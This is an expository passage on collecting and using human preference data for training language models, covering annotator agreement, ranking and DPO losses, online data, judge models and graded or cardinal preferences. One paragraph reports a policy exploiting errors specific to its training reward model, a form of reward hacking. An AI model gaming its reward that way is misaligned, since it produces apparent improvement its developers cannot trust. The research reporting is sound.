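The wording of the question also matters. For Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two responses. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, which helped to find faults but was less useful for teaching good behaviour. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to ask for the better response instead. OpenAI instructed its annotators to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged when asked what happens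 if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

Developers check the choices by measuring how often two people pick the same response, which would be 50% of the time if they guessed. InstructGPT's annotators, whom OpenAI screened, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing rather than their choices, and later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons.

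These rates imply that many labels are doubtful. Suppose every pair has a correct winner and each annotator independently finds it with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so an agreement rate of 72.6% means that $p$ is about 84% and roughly one label in six is wrong. A majority vote among three such annotators would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the price. OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons because of the cost. Some disagreements are differences in taste or values, and a vote on those would only record the majority's view.

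The last step is to discard some pairs. OpenAI's interface encouraged annotators to declare ties, but OpenAI dropped the ties before training. Anthropic left out every comparison in which the annotator gave the weakest available preference. This rule removed only the lowest grade, although *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' data practices, takes it to mean that one response had to be considerably better. Meta kept its lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", but removed pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

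| | InstructGPT | Anthropic | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses | About 162,000 pairs | 1,418,091 pairs |
| Source of prompts | Mostly customers | Crowdworkers | Annotators |
| Agreement | 72.6% between annotators | About 63% between researchers and crowdworkers | No comparable figure for the training data |
| Ties or weakest preferences in training | No | No | Yes |

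### Ranking several responses at once

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed each annotator between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. An annotator who judged those 36 pairs separately would read 72 responses instead of nine. Across InstructGPT's training prompts, the rankings contain somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties.

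The 36 pairs are not independent, however, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine responses can be put in 362,880 orders, and specifying one takes about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent choices could carry. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the annotator overlooks the twelve-minute boiling time in response B and ranks B first when it belongs last, all eight pairs containing B will have the wrong winner.

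This overlap caused trouble in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. With nine responses to a prompt, the model could update on the same response eight times. Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss over them:

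$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{(y_c,\,y_r)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair in the ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a prompt with nine responses the same weight as a prompt with four. The reward model scores each response once and uses that score in every pair that includes it, which saves computation. A training batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

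With this method, the reward model no longer overfitted in one pass. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups, about the rate at which annotators agreed with each other, and 69.6% of the choices made by annotators in the group left out.

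In OpenAI's labelling interface, labellers also scored each response from 1 to 7 before ranking the responses, but the reward model's loss uses only the ranking.

### Why comparisons get harder as models improve

A weak model may give one sensible response to the egg question and one that would leave the yolk hard. A stronger model might give two good responses, one recommending six minutes and the other six and a half. Which is better depends on the size of the egg and whether it came from the fridge, and most annotators couldn't tell without cooking both.

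Meta's data shows this trend over 14 weekly batches. The share of pairs in the lowest grade rose sharply, while the share with a "significantly better" response fell. *Llama 2* attributes this to improvements in the models that supplied the responses. The prompts also became more complex over the same period, so the models may not be the only cause. The average combined length of the prompt, earlier conversation and a single response grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, so the later comparisons probably took longer to read as well as being harder to decide.

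Close pairs are also hard to learn from. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator rated one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference got the lowest grade. People also have trouble with close comparisons. In a separate evaluation of finished models, three annotators judged each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest when the two models were about equally good.

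Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their reward models, which became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. They suggest three reasons: telling good responses apart may require more ability, the training data contained few good responses, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. Their test doesn't separate these effects. Collecting more comparisons between strong responses would help with the shortage in the training data, but not necessarily with the other two problems.

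Reading more slowly doesn't always make up for an annotator's missing knowledge. OpenAI generally told its annotators to skip tasks outside their expertise, which protects the quality of the labels but leaves those tasks unlabeled. An annotator who lacks the knowledge to judge a response may rely on how confident and well written it seems, and a reward model can have the same weakness. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a detailed response with subtle errors to one that admitted not knowing. This test may have been unusually difficult, because people had written both responses and the reward model had been trained only on text from models.

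### Stored pairs and fresh responses

During training, the policy begins to generate responses unlike those in the dataset. In RLHF, the reward model can score these new responses as they appear, while DPO in its original form trains only on the stored pairs.

A reward model can also go out of date. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score highly on one reward model and used the other to check its progress. The two gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement came from exploiting errors specific to that model.

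To address this, both companies collected new comparisons. Meta gathered them from its latest models before each round of training, because its developers had found that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on unfamiliar responses. Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week during the last phase of collection, which took about five weeks. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, although Bai and colleagues note that the crowdworkers had probably become better at the task during the project.

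But a model trained only on recent responses can lose some of its abilities. The third version of Meta's chat model learned only from the best responses of the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from earlier versions solved the problem.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much fresh responses matter for DPO. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and varied how often they updated the model generating the responses to the latest version of the policy. In offline training they never updated it, so every response came from the starting model. In online training they updated it at every step, and in semi-online training every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The comparison is strict because even the offline pairs contained the model's own responses,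 while many public datasets contain responses from other models.

The researchers collected pairs for mathematics and conversation. For mathematics, a program checked the final result of each response, and the researchers paired a randomly chosen correct response with a randomly chosen incorrect one. Roughly half of the problems in a batch gave no pair because the model's responses were all correct or all incorrect. For conversation, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

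They also trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and favours those with an above-average reward. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and results on two conversation tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge model.

| Training | Generating model updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
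|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step, given standard errors of more than one point. In conversation, updating every 100 steps was too unstable, but updating every 10 steps gave most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. It gave less on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, but with an older version of GPT-4 as judge the scores were almost identical, at 59.4 for every 10 steps and 60.1 for every step.

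GRPO had no consistent advantage over online DPO. At least in these tests, then, much of the gap between ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning seems to come from training on older responses rather than from the loss function.

No human annotators took part, and people would find it very hard to label pairs at this pace. In the conversation task, 32 steps covered all 1,000 prompts, so each step used about 31 pairs. Generating fresh responses every 10 steps would require about 310 new comparisons each time, and 150 rounds of labelling over the full 1,500 steps. At Meta's rate of one batch a week, those rounds would take almost three years. Semi-online DPO therefore depends on a reward model, a judge model or a program to label the pairs, which removes some of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

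Generating new responses less often may still be worthwhile. Lanchantin and colleagues cite earlier work in which doing so only after a full pass through the data often beat offline DPO. Their own experiments include no interval between 100 steps and never, so they don't show how much a developer would gain from, for example, two or three rounds of human labelling. They also used only one starting model. In conversation, the responses grew longer during training because the reward model favoured length, though both tests include some correction for this.

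In a further experiment, the researchers paired every correct response to each mathematics problem with every incorrect one and averaged the losses, instead of choosing a single pair at random. Performance hardly changed. Extra pairs from the same prompt seem to add little when the only label is correct or incorrect. This may not be true of a human ranking of nine responses, which contains finer distinctions.

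### Choosing which pairs to label

With a limited budget, developers can try to label only the most informative pairs. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a platform that uses a simple version of this idea to evaluate models rather than train them. Users talk to two models and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024, the platform had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. It collects more votes on pairs of models with similar performance, where the result is most uncertain, so it needs fewer votes overall to get a stable ranking.

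Uncertainty is harder to use in training. A reward model's prediction for a pair may be uncertain because the model hasn't yet learned what annotators prefer, in which case a label would help. But if the prediction is uncertain because the responses are equally good, a single label is nearly random. Thousands of votes on the same two models average out this noise, but most training pairs get only one label.

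Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tried to target the first kind of uncertainty. They note that the original RLHF method trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which these models disagreed most, which made performance worse in some tasks. Their method uses one reward model and examines about 512 parameters in its last layer. The less a small change to these parameters worsens the fit to the existing comparisons, the more settings are plausible and the less certain the model's scores are. This technique, the Laplace approximation, gives a range of plausible reward models without training each of them.

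The method then chooses a pair of responses. For the first, it draws one plausible reward model at random and takes the candidate with the highest score under that model. It chooses the second by how strong a rival it is, how uncertain its chance of winning is, or a mixture of the two. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the mixture, with 0 favouring uncertainty and 1 favouring strong rivals.

The test used a very small language model, with 70 million parameters, and another reward model replaced the annotator. After 1,400 comparisons, the best setting predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly, while ordinary sampling reached 56.1%. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.2 points. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run.

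Training on 1,400 well-chosen pairs gave better results than training on 3,500 ordinary ones, but this apparent 60% reduction is uncertain. The two experiments used different numbers of test prompts, and the ordinary method got slightly worse with more than twice as much data, which suggests noise or a training problem. Cercola and colleagues did not measure how many labels each method needed to reach the same accuracy on language, but they did report a reduction in a numerical test, finding the lowest point of a five-dimensional function. Their method matched the final error of an older method 200 comparisons earlier, using 20% of its comparison budget. The older method also chose its own comparisons, so this result doesn't show how many fewer comparisons active selection needs than random choice. The researchers also did not have people judge a policy trained on the resulting language reward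 model.

### Replacing the annotator

Developers have long supplemented paid comparisons with cheaper ones. Anthropic trained its reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on crowdworker data. *Decoding Alignment* explains that the communities' up-votes served as the preference signal. Meta's training data also included public datasets, the largest of which contained about a million comparisons from StackExchange. These votes cost nothing to collect, but they come from people who were not following the developers' guidelines.

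Judge models, which can follow written guidelines, have changed the cost of comparisons much more. The GPT-4o judgements in the Tülu 3 recipe cost as much as about 670 hours of human work at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, enough time to read around 27,000 pairs of the average length in Meta's data. The 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues and by Cercola and colleagues also relied on automatic labels, though Lanchantin and colleagues labelled conversations with a reward model that scores each response rather than choosing between two.

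A judge model may also be more consistent than a single crowdworker. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared scores from OpenAI's o3 with those of 468 crowdworkers on 900 responses, each scored by about five crowdworkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.583, while an individual crowdworker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320. The researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed and tended to side with o3. They suggest that the crowdworkers lacked time or knowledge of the subject.

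This is evidence for replacing one hurried crowdworker, but not an expert or the average of five people. The study also concerns scores for single responses rather than comparisons. A judge model can share the weaknesses of the models it judges, such as a bias towards long responses, and repeating the judgement would not remove them. Human comparisons are still useful for finding such errors, even where they are too slow and expensive to supply most of the training data.

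## What a binary choice leaves out: the strength of a preference

A comparison records which response is better but not how much better it is. Suppose a developer is choosing between two models whose responses differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice on one prompt, while Model B has better spelling and style on the other two. If each improvement counts as one win, Model B leads by two to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 to the developer and each improvement in spelling and style is worth 0.2, Model A is much better.

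*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this example to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. Comparisons are ordinal, so they give only an order. To weigh one prompt against another, a developer needs cardinal data, which give sizes that people can meaningfully add and compare.

### Why comparisons can't always identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can find the best available model in every case if it uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts. Model A gives the better response to a medical question, and Model B writes the better birthday poem. A health service and a magazine agree on both judgements, but the health service prefers Model A because it cares more about the medical question, and the magazine prefers Model B because it cares more about the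 poem. They would still label every pair of responses identically, so a method that uses only those labels must give them the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the health service and the magazine would agree on those too.

The theorem shows that a method trained on comparisons can't be guaranteed to pick the right model, but it doesn't show how often such a method picks the wrong one. Developers could work around this limit by giving medical prompts more weight in training, using knowledge that isn't in the comparisons. They could also ask people to compare whole models, though Whitfill and Slocum note that a person might need weeks to choose between two.

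Training improves a model on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. The comparisons contained no information about which pairs deserved priority.

### How much Bradley–Terry can recover

The proof assumes that people's choices involve no randomness. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that they do, and that people choose the better response more consistently when the reward gap is larger. If the health service's gap is 3 on the medical question and 0.5 on the poem, its annotators should choose the better response 95% of the time for the question and 62% for the poem. For the magazine, whose gaps are reversed, the percentages would be too. Enough repeated labels would then show which prompt each organization cares about more.

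Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one label for each pair, which can't show how often people would disagree. This is true of a pair in isolation, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs. If annotators choose the safer response in 95 out of 100 different medical pairs, the reward model can learn a reward gap of about 3 for that kind of difference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that standard RLHF relies entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn preference strength, which is hard to do robustly.

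The other, more serious objection is that binary choices can't in practice show how strong a preference is when nearly everyone shares it. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry gives both pairs the same large gap. In principle, a larger gap would mean that people choose the worse response less often, but with a gap of 10 they already choose it only about once in 22,000 comparisons. With a gap of 100, this falls to about once in $10^{43}$. No dataset could distinguish these two rates, and annotators probably click the wrong button more often than either.

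Disagreement among annotators can also make an important difference look small. If a medical error is hard to spot, annotators may split almost evenly, and the reward model will learn a small gap between the two responses even though the error could harm somebody.

### Asking annotators what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators to rank pairs of responses and enter the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. For some pairs, the annotators instead gave the improvement a value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgements of responses from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and Chatbot Arena. One annotator entered 6.34 for a full explanation of data structures over a response that was only a spreadsheet error code. A more formal and informative explanation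 of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. The annotators estimated that entering a price made each item take 6–10% longer.

Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a rating of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a rating of 1. This assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator. To make values comparable across annotators, they divided each person's values by the standard deviation of those values.

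Their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), trains the gap between the two implicit rewards, $\Delta$, to match the stated payment $w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}}=(\Delta-w)^2$$

Both responses share a prompt, so the normalising term still cancels. IPO also uses a squared error, but with the same target for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model trained on payments in this way would lead to the most preferred model if it had accurate payments for every possible pair of responses to every prompt.

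The researchers first tested CDPO on choices between two models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say directly which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. DPO in effect counted wins here, so counting wins usually gave the right result. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. Both counts include 12 cases in which the annotator was indifferent and either choice counted as correct. But the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which can exaggerate an effect.

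A second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on labels from a reward model instead of human annotators. CDPO received the exact gap between the reward model's scores, while DPO received only the winner. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still be better with a tenth of the data, but these figures support a reduction to a seventh at most. Real annotators also don't give exact strengths, and the same kind of reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores.

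The third experiment trained the same Mistral model on the human payments. The first five rows of the table show how often the implicit reward ranked the two responses in the same order as the annotator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a judge model, rated how important each difference was and classified it as substance or style. The last row shows wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
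| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style. But guessing would get 50% in each of the first five rows, so neither model had learned much about the annotators' choices overall. Both lost more than 94% of their comparisons with GPT-4. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, both got 34%, worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results.

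The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments didn't differ greatly, but their annotators were pricing responses to questions that other people had asked. Someone who doesn't have an illness may find it hard to say what a correct treatment for it is worth. Only one annotator labeled each training pair, and on a small shared set the annotators agreed about 67% of the time. When an annotator puts a high price on the wrong response, CDPO learns a larger error than usual.

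Other evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Slocum take it as evidence against Bradley–Terry that the payments followed a more sharply peaked distribution than the logistic one. But Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, not for the gaps across different pairs. CDPO also predicted payments with 56% less squared error than DPO, which suggests that the payments contain some signal, but the comparison is uneven because only CDPO trained on payments.

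### Using graded choices in the loss

Many developers already collect a simpler measure of strength. For Llama 2, for example, Meta's annotators chose one of four grades for how much better their preferred response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". To use these grades in training, developers have to convert each one to a number, $m$, and decide where to put it in the loss.

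Llama 2's reward model was trained with a loss that subtracts a margin from the reward gap inside the logistic function. Nvidia researchers later proposed a scaled loss, which instead multiplies the plain loss by $m$. The table compares these with the plain loss and CDPO's squared error for a pair with a strength of 3. $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards, whether they come from a reward model or are implicit in a policy.

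| Loss | Formula | At $\Delta=1$ | At $\Delta=5$ | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.31 | 0.01 | Nowhere: it keeps falling |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | 2.13 | 0.13 | Nowhere: it keeps falling |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.94 | 0.02 | Nowhere: it keeps falling |
| Squared error | $(\Delta-m)^2$ | 4.00 | 4.00 | At a gap of exactly 3 |

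At a gap of 1, the reward model ranks the pair correctly but underestimates the difference. The slope of the loss, which sets the size of the correction, is 0.27 for the plain loss, 0.88 with the margin and 0.81 with scaling. The margin and scaled losses therefore have similar effects at this gap, but at a gap of 3 the slope is still 0.50 with the margin and only 0.14 with scaling.

The margin shifts the gap that training aims for, while scaling changes only how much the pair counts. In the scaled loss, a strength of 3 has the same effect as entering the comparison three times. At a strength of 0, the margin loss becomes the plain loss, while the pair contributes nothing to the scaled loss.

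The margin and scaling methods also respond differently to confident mistakes. Suppose an annotator marks the wrong response as significantly better, and the reward model already scores the right one higher by 3. The slope of the plain loss is 0.95. Adding the margin raises the slope to just under 1, which is its upper limit. Scaling raises it to 2.86, so the mistake pushes the reward model in the wrong direction about three times as strongly.

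DPO with an offset (ODPO) applies the margin to DPO's implicit rewards. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, derive it by adding random Gumbel noise to each reward. The Bradley–Terry probability is then the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward exceeds the rejected response's. ODPO uses the probability that it does so by at least the offset. The offset is an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' scores, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. When $\alpha=0$, ODPO is the same as DPO.

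In the egg example, response A had a rating of 4 and response B had a 2. If the offset is the difference in ratings multiplied by an $\alpha$ of 0.5, it equals 1. At the earlier implicit reward gap of 0.3, this offset raises the loss from 0.55 to 1.10 and the slope from 0.43 to 0.67.

Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on steering language models towards positive film reviews and away from toxic text. For the film reviews, they used GPT-2 Large, an early and fairly small model. They ran ODPO and DPO with many settings and looked for those that no other setting beat on both reward and closeness to the reference model. In six tests with different amounts of data, ODPO accounted for between 57% and 100% of these settings. They also tested summarisation, using human scores to calculate the offsets. ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average across sampling temperatures.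 Human scores add information that comparisons lack, so Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't apply when the offsets come from them. Whitfill and Slocum describe ODPO as taking its preference strengths from a reward model trained on comparisons, which isn't true of the summarisation experiment.

An offset still depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 9 and 7 have the same effect as scores of 3 and 1. In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) also use the scores themselves. Their loss has one term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response, one that widens the gap between the two responses and one that makes the rejected response less probable. If both responses are good and have similar scores, only the first term applies. If both are bad, training only makes the rejected response less probable. For UltraFeedback, they counted scores of at least 7 out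 of 10 as good and scores below 4 as bad. The method also lets developers use near-ties, which Nath and colleagues put at about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs, but it requires a score for each response.

### "Slightly better" as a fraction

The numbers in margin and scaled losses are somewhat arbitrary. Nothing in the phrase "slightly better" shows whether $m$ should be 1 or 0.3. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest giving each grade a definite meaning. Annotators would choose "slightly better" if they thought that 75% of people would prefer that response. The label for the pair is then $z=0.75$, and the loss is

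$$\mathcal{L}=-z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

A label of 1 gives the standard loss. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\log 3$, about 1.1, where the predicted chance of winning is 75%. The loss is 0.56 at that gap and rises to 0.80 at a gap of 3. A fractional label therefore stops training from widening the gap indefinitely when one response is only slightly better. A tie gets a label of 0.5, so its loss is lowest at a gap of zero. The same formula works for DPO with implicit rewards, and unlike the older models of ties, it needs no extra constant.

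The method depends on one condition, which Liu and colleagues call the wisdom of the crowd. For each pair, the average label across annotators must equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. They take the name from a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox weighed.

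Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. With binary labels, 80% of annotators would enter 1 and the rest 0, so the labels would have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. If annotators could also declare a tie, 60% might enter 1 and 40% enter 0.5. The average would still be 0.8, but the variance would fall to 0.06, so labels would on average be closer to the true preference rate. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their condition, a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones.

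To test this, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the share of people who would prefer each response, and generated labels from its estimates. The five-grade labels were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They trained smaller reward models on the labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models on unfamiliar pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
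|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Estimated share itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a middle grade. On new pairs from the training dataset, the four kinds of label gave accuracies within about half a point of each other. In a separate experiment, varying the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed produced no consistent trend on RewardBench, though training only on ties failed completely.

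These labels satisfied the wisdom-of-the-crowd condition by design. Human annotators may be unable to estimate how many people would agree with them, and those with unusual tastes may overestimate that number. Part of the benefit may come from the 27-billion-parameter model, because finer labels pass on more of what it learned. In real projects, binary choices lose some of this information before training begins. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference strength, merged the two strongest and discarded the rest.

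Fractional labels don't solve the problem in Whitfill and Slocum's example either, because they record what fraction of people prefer a response, not how much the preference matters. If almost everyone prefers the response without the spelling mistake, its label is close to 1, just like the label for the medical correction.

### Response time

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the time an annotator takes could reveal its strength without any extra questions. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the reward gap, with some random movement. The annotator decides when it reaches a threshold for one of the responses. With the threshold set to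 1,

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(2\Delta),\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{\tanh\Delta}{\Delta}$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with the gap doubled. At a gap of 3, annotators choose A in 99.8% of comparisons and take 0.33 units of time on average. Increasing the gap to 6 halves the average time to 0.17 units but raises the share of choices for A only to 99.9994%. Response time could therefore help distinguish the strengths of preferences when choices are nearly unanimous.

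If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly $\Delta$. Most pairs have only one choice and one time, however, so Sawarni and colleagues first make a rough estimate of the gap, $\hat\Delta$, and of the expected time, $\hat t$. They then minimise

$$\big(Y-(T-\hat t)\,\hat\Delta-\Delta\,\hat t\,\big)^2$$

where $Y$ is the recorded choice and $T$ the recorded time. The middle term corrects for the difference between the recorded and expected times, and it makes the final estimate insensitive to small errors in the rough ones. For linear reward functions, they prove that the error of a method using only choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly. It also gave more accurate rewards in experiments, including one on preferences between images, but the researchers simulated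 all the response times with the same drift-diffusion model.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a model that infers a new person's preferences from a few examples, without further training. The paper proves that binary choices can leave the model's predictions biased even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times can remove the bias. But the proof is for a single-layer network that has to recover the person's preferences with a fixed linear rule. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, ordinary logistic regression can recover the same preferences from enough varied comparisons. The bias therefore seems to come from the simplified network, although the paper presents it as a fundamental limit of binary labels.

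For text, a more practical problem is that response time depends on how long a difference takes to check. An annotator can notice a spelling mistake immediately but may need several minutes to check a dose of medicine. The choice based on spelling would then count as the stronger preference, even though a wrong dose matters more. Long responses also take longer to read, and some people read more slowly.

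Kaufmann and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by comparing times only within groups, such as choices by the same annotator. Suppose one annotator makes a choice in 5 seconds and another choice in 20. Their method, ResponseRank, trains the reward model so that both gaps are positive and the gap for the faster choice, $\Delta_1$, is larger than the gap for the slower one, $\Delta_2$. It does this by maximising the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$, 0:

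$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

With only one choice in the group, this becomes the Bradley–Terry probability. The method needs only the order of the response times, so it also works with other signs of preference strength. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched Bradley–Terry's performance using 61–83% of the data.

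The researchers then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models. Four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Response time did not improve the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the recorded time included answering other questions about each pair. The stated strengths raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry, perhaps partly because there were only two grades. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

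The most useful sign of a preference's strength was how many of the four people agreed. Using this count raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. This supports the idea that disagreement contains information about strength, at least when a dataset has several labels for each pair. But the money spent on four labels per pair would buy single labels for four times as many pairs.

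## Numerical ratings and how they become a reward

The margins and offsets described so far need a number for each pair. A common way to get one is to ask annotators to rate each response on a fixed scale. A rating doesn't require a second response, and a reward model can learn to predict it directly. The main weakness is that a 4 from one annotator may not mean the same as a 4 from another.

### The regression reward model

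To rate a response, an annotator reads the prompt, the response and a description of each grade, then enters the grade that fits best. In *HelpSteer* (2023), Wang, Dong and colleagues had annotators rate each response in an Nvidia dataset independently of the others. They point out that the work of rating grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the work of comparing every pair grows with the square of that number. A ranking like OpenAI's also avoids most of the extra reading that comparing every pair would require.

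A regression reward model has the same structure as a Bradley–Terry one, but it learns to predict the rating $s$ by squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

In the egg example, response A had a rating of 4 and response B a 2. A reward model that overvalues friendliness might predict 3.1 for A and 3.6 for B, giving squared-error losses of 0.81 and 2.56. Training raises the prediction for A and lowers the prediction for B. The push on B's prediction is nearly twice as strong because the slope of the loss is proportional to the error. B's rating would be just as useful if nobody had rated A. Adding 100 to both predictions would raise each loss to about 10,000, but it would not change a Bradley–Terry loss.

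When annotators disagree about a response, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts their average rating. This solves the problem in Casper and colleagues' example, where Bradley–Terry favoured type X although type Y was worth more on average. A regression reward model would learn the averages, 4 for Y and 1 for X, and favour Y.

Accurate predictions also put responses in the right order. The model will rank A above B as long as each prediction is off by less than 1. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error lowers an upper bound on ordering errors. But close pairs remain difficult, since errors of 0.3 can reverse the order of two responses rated 4 and 3.5.

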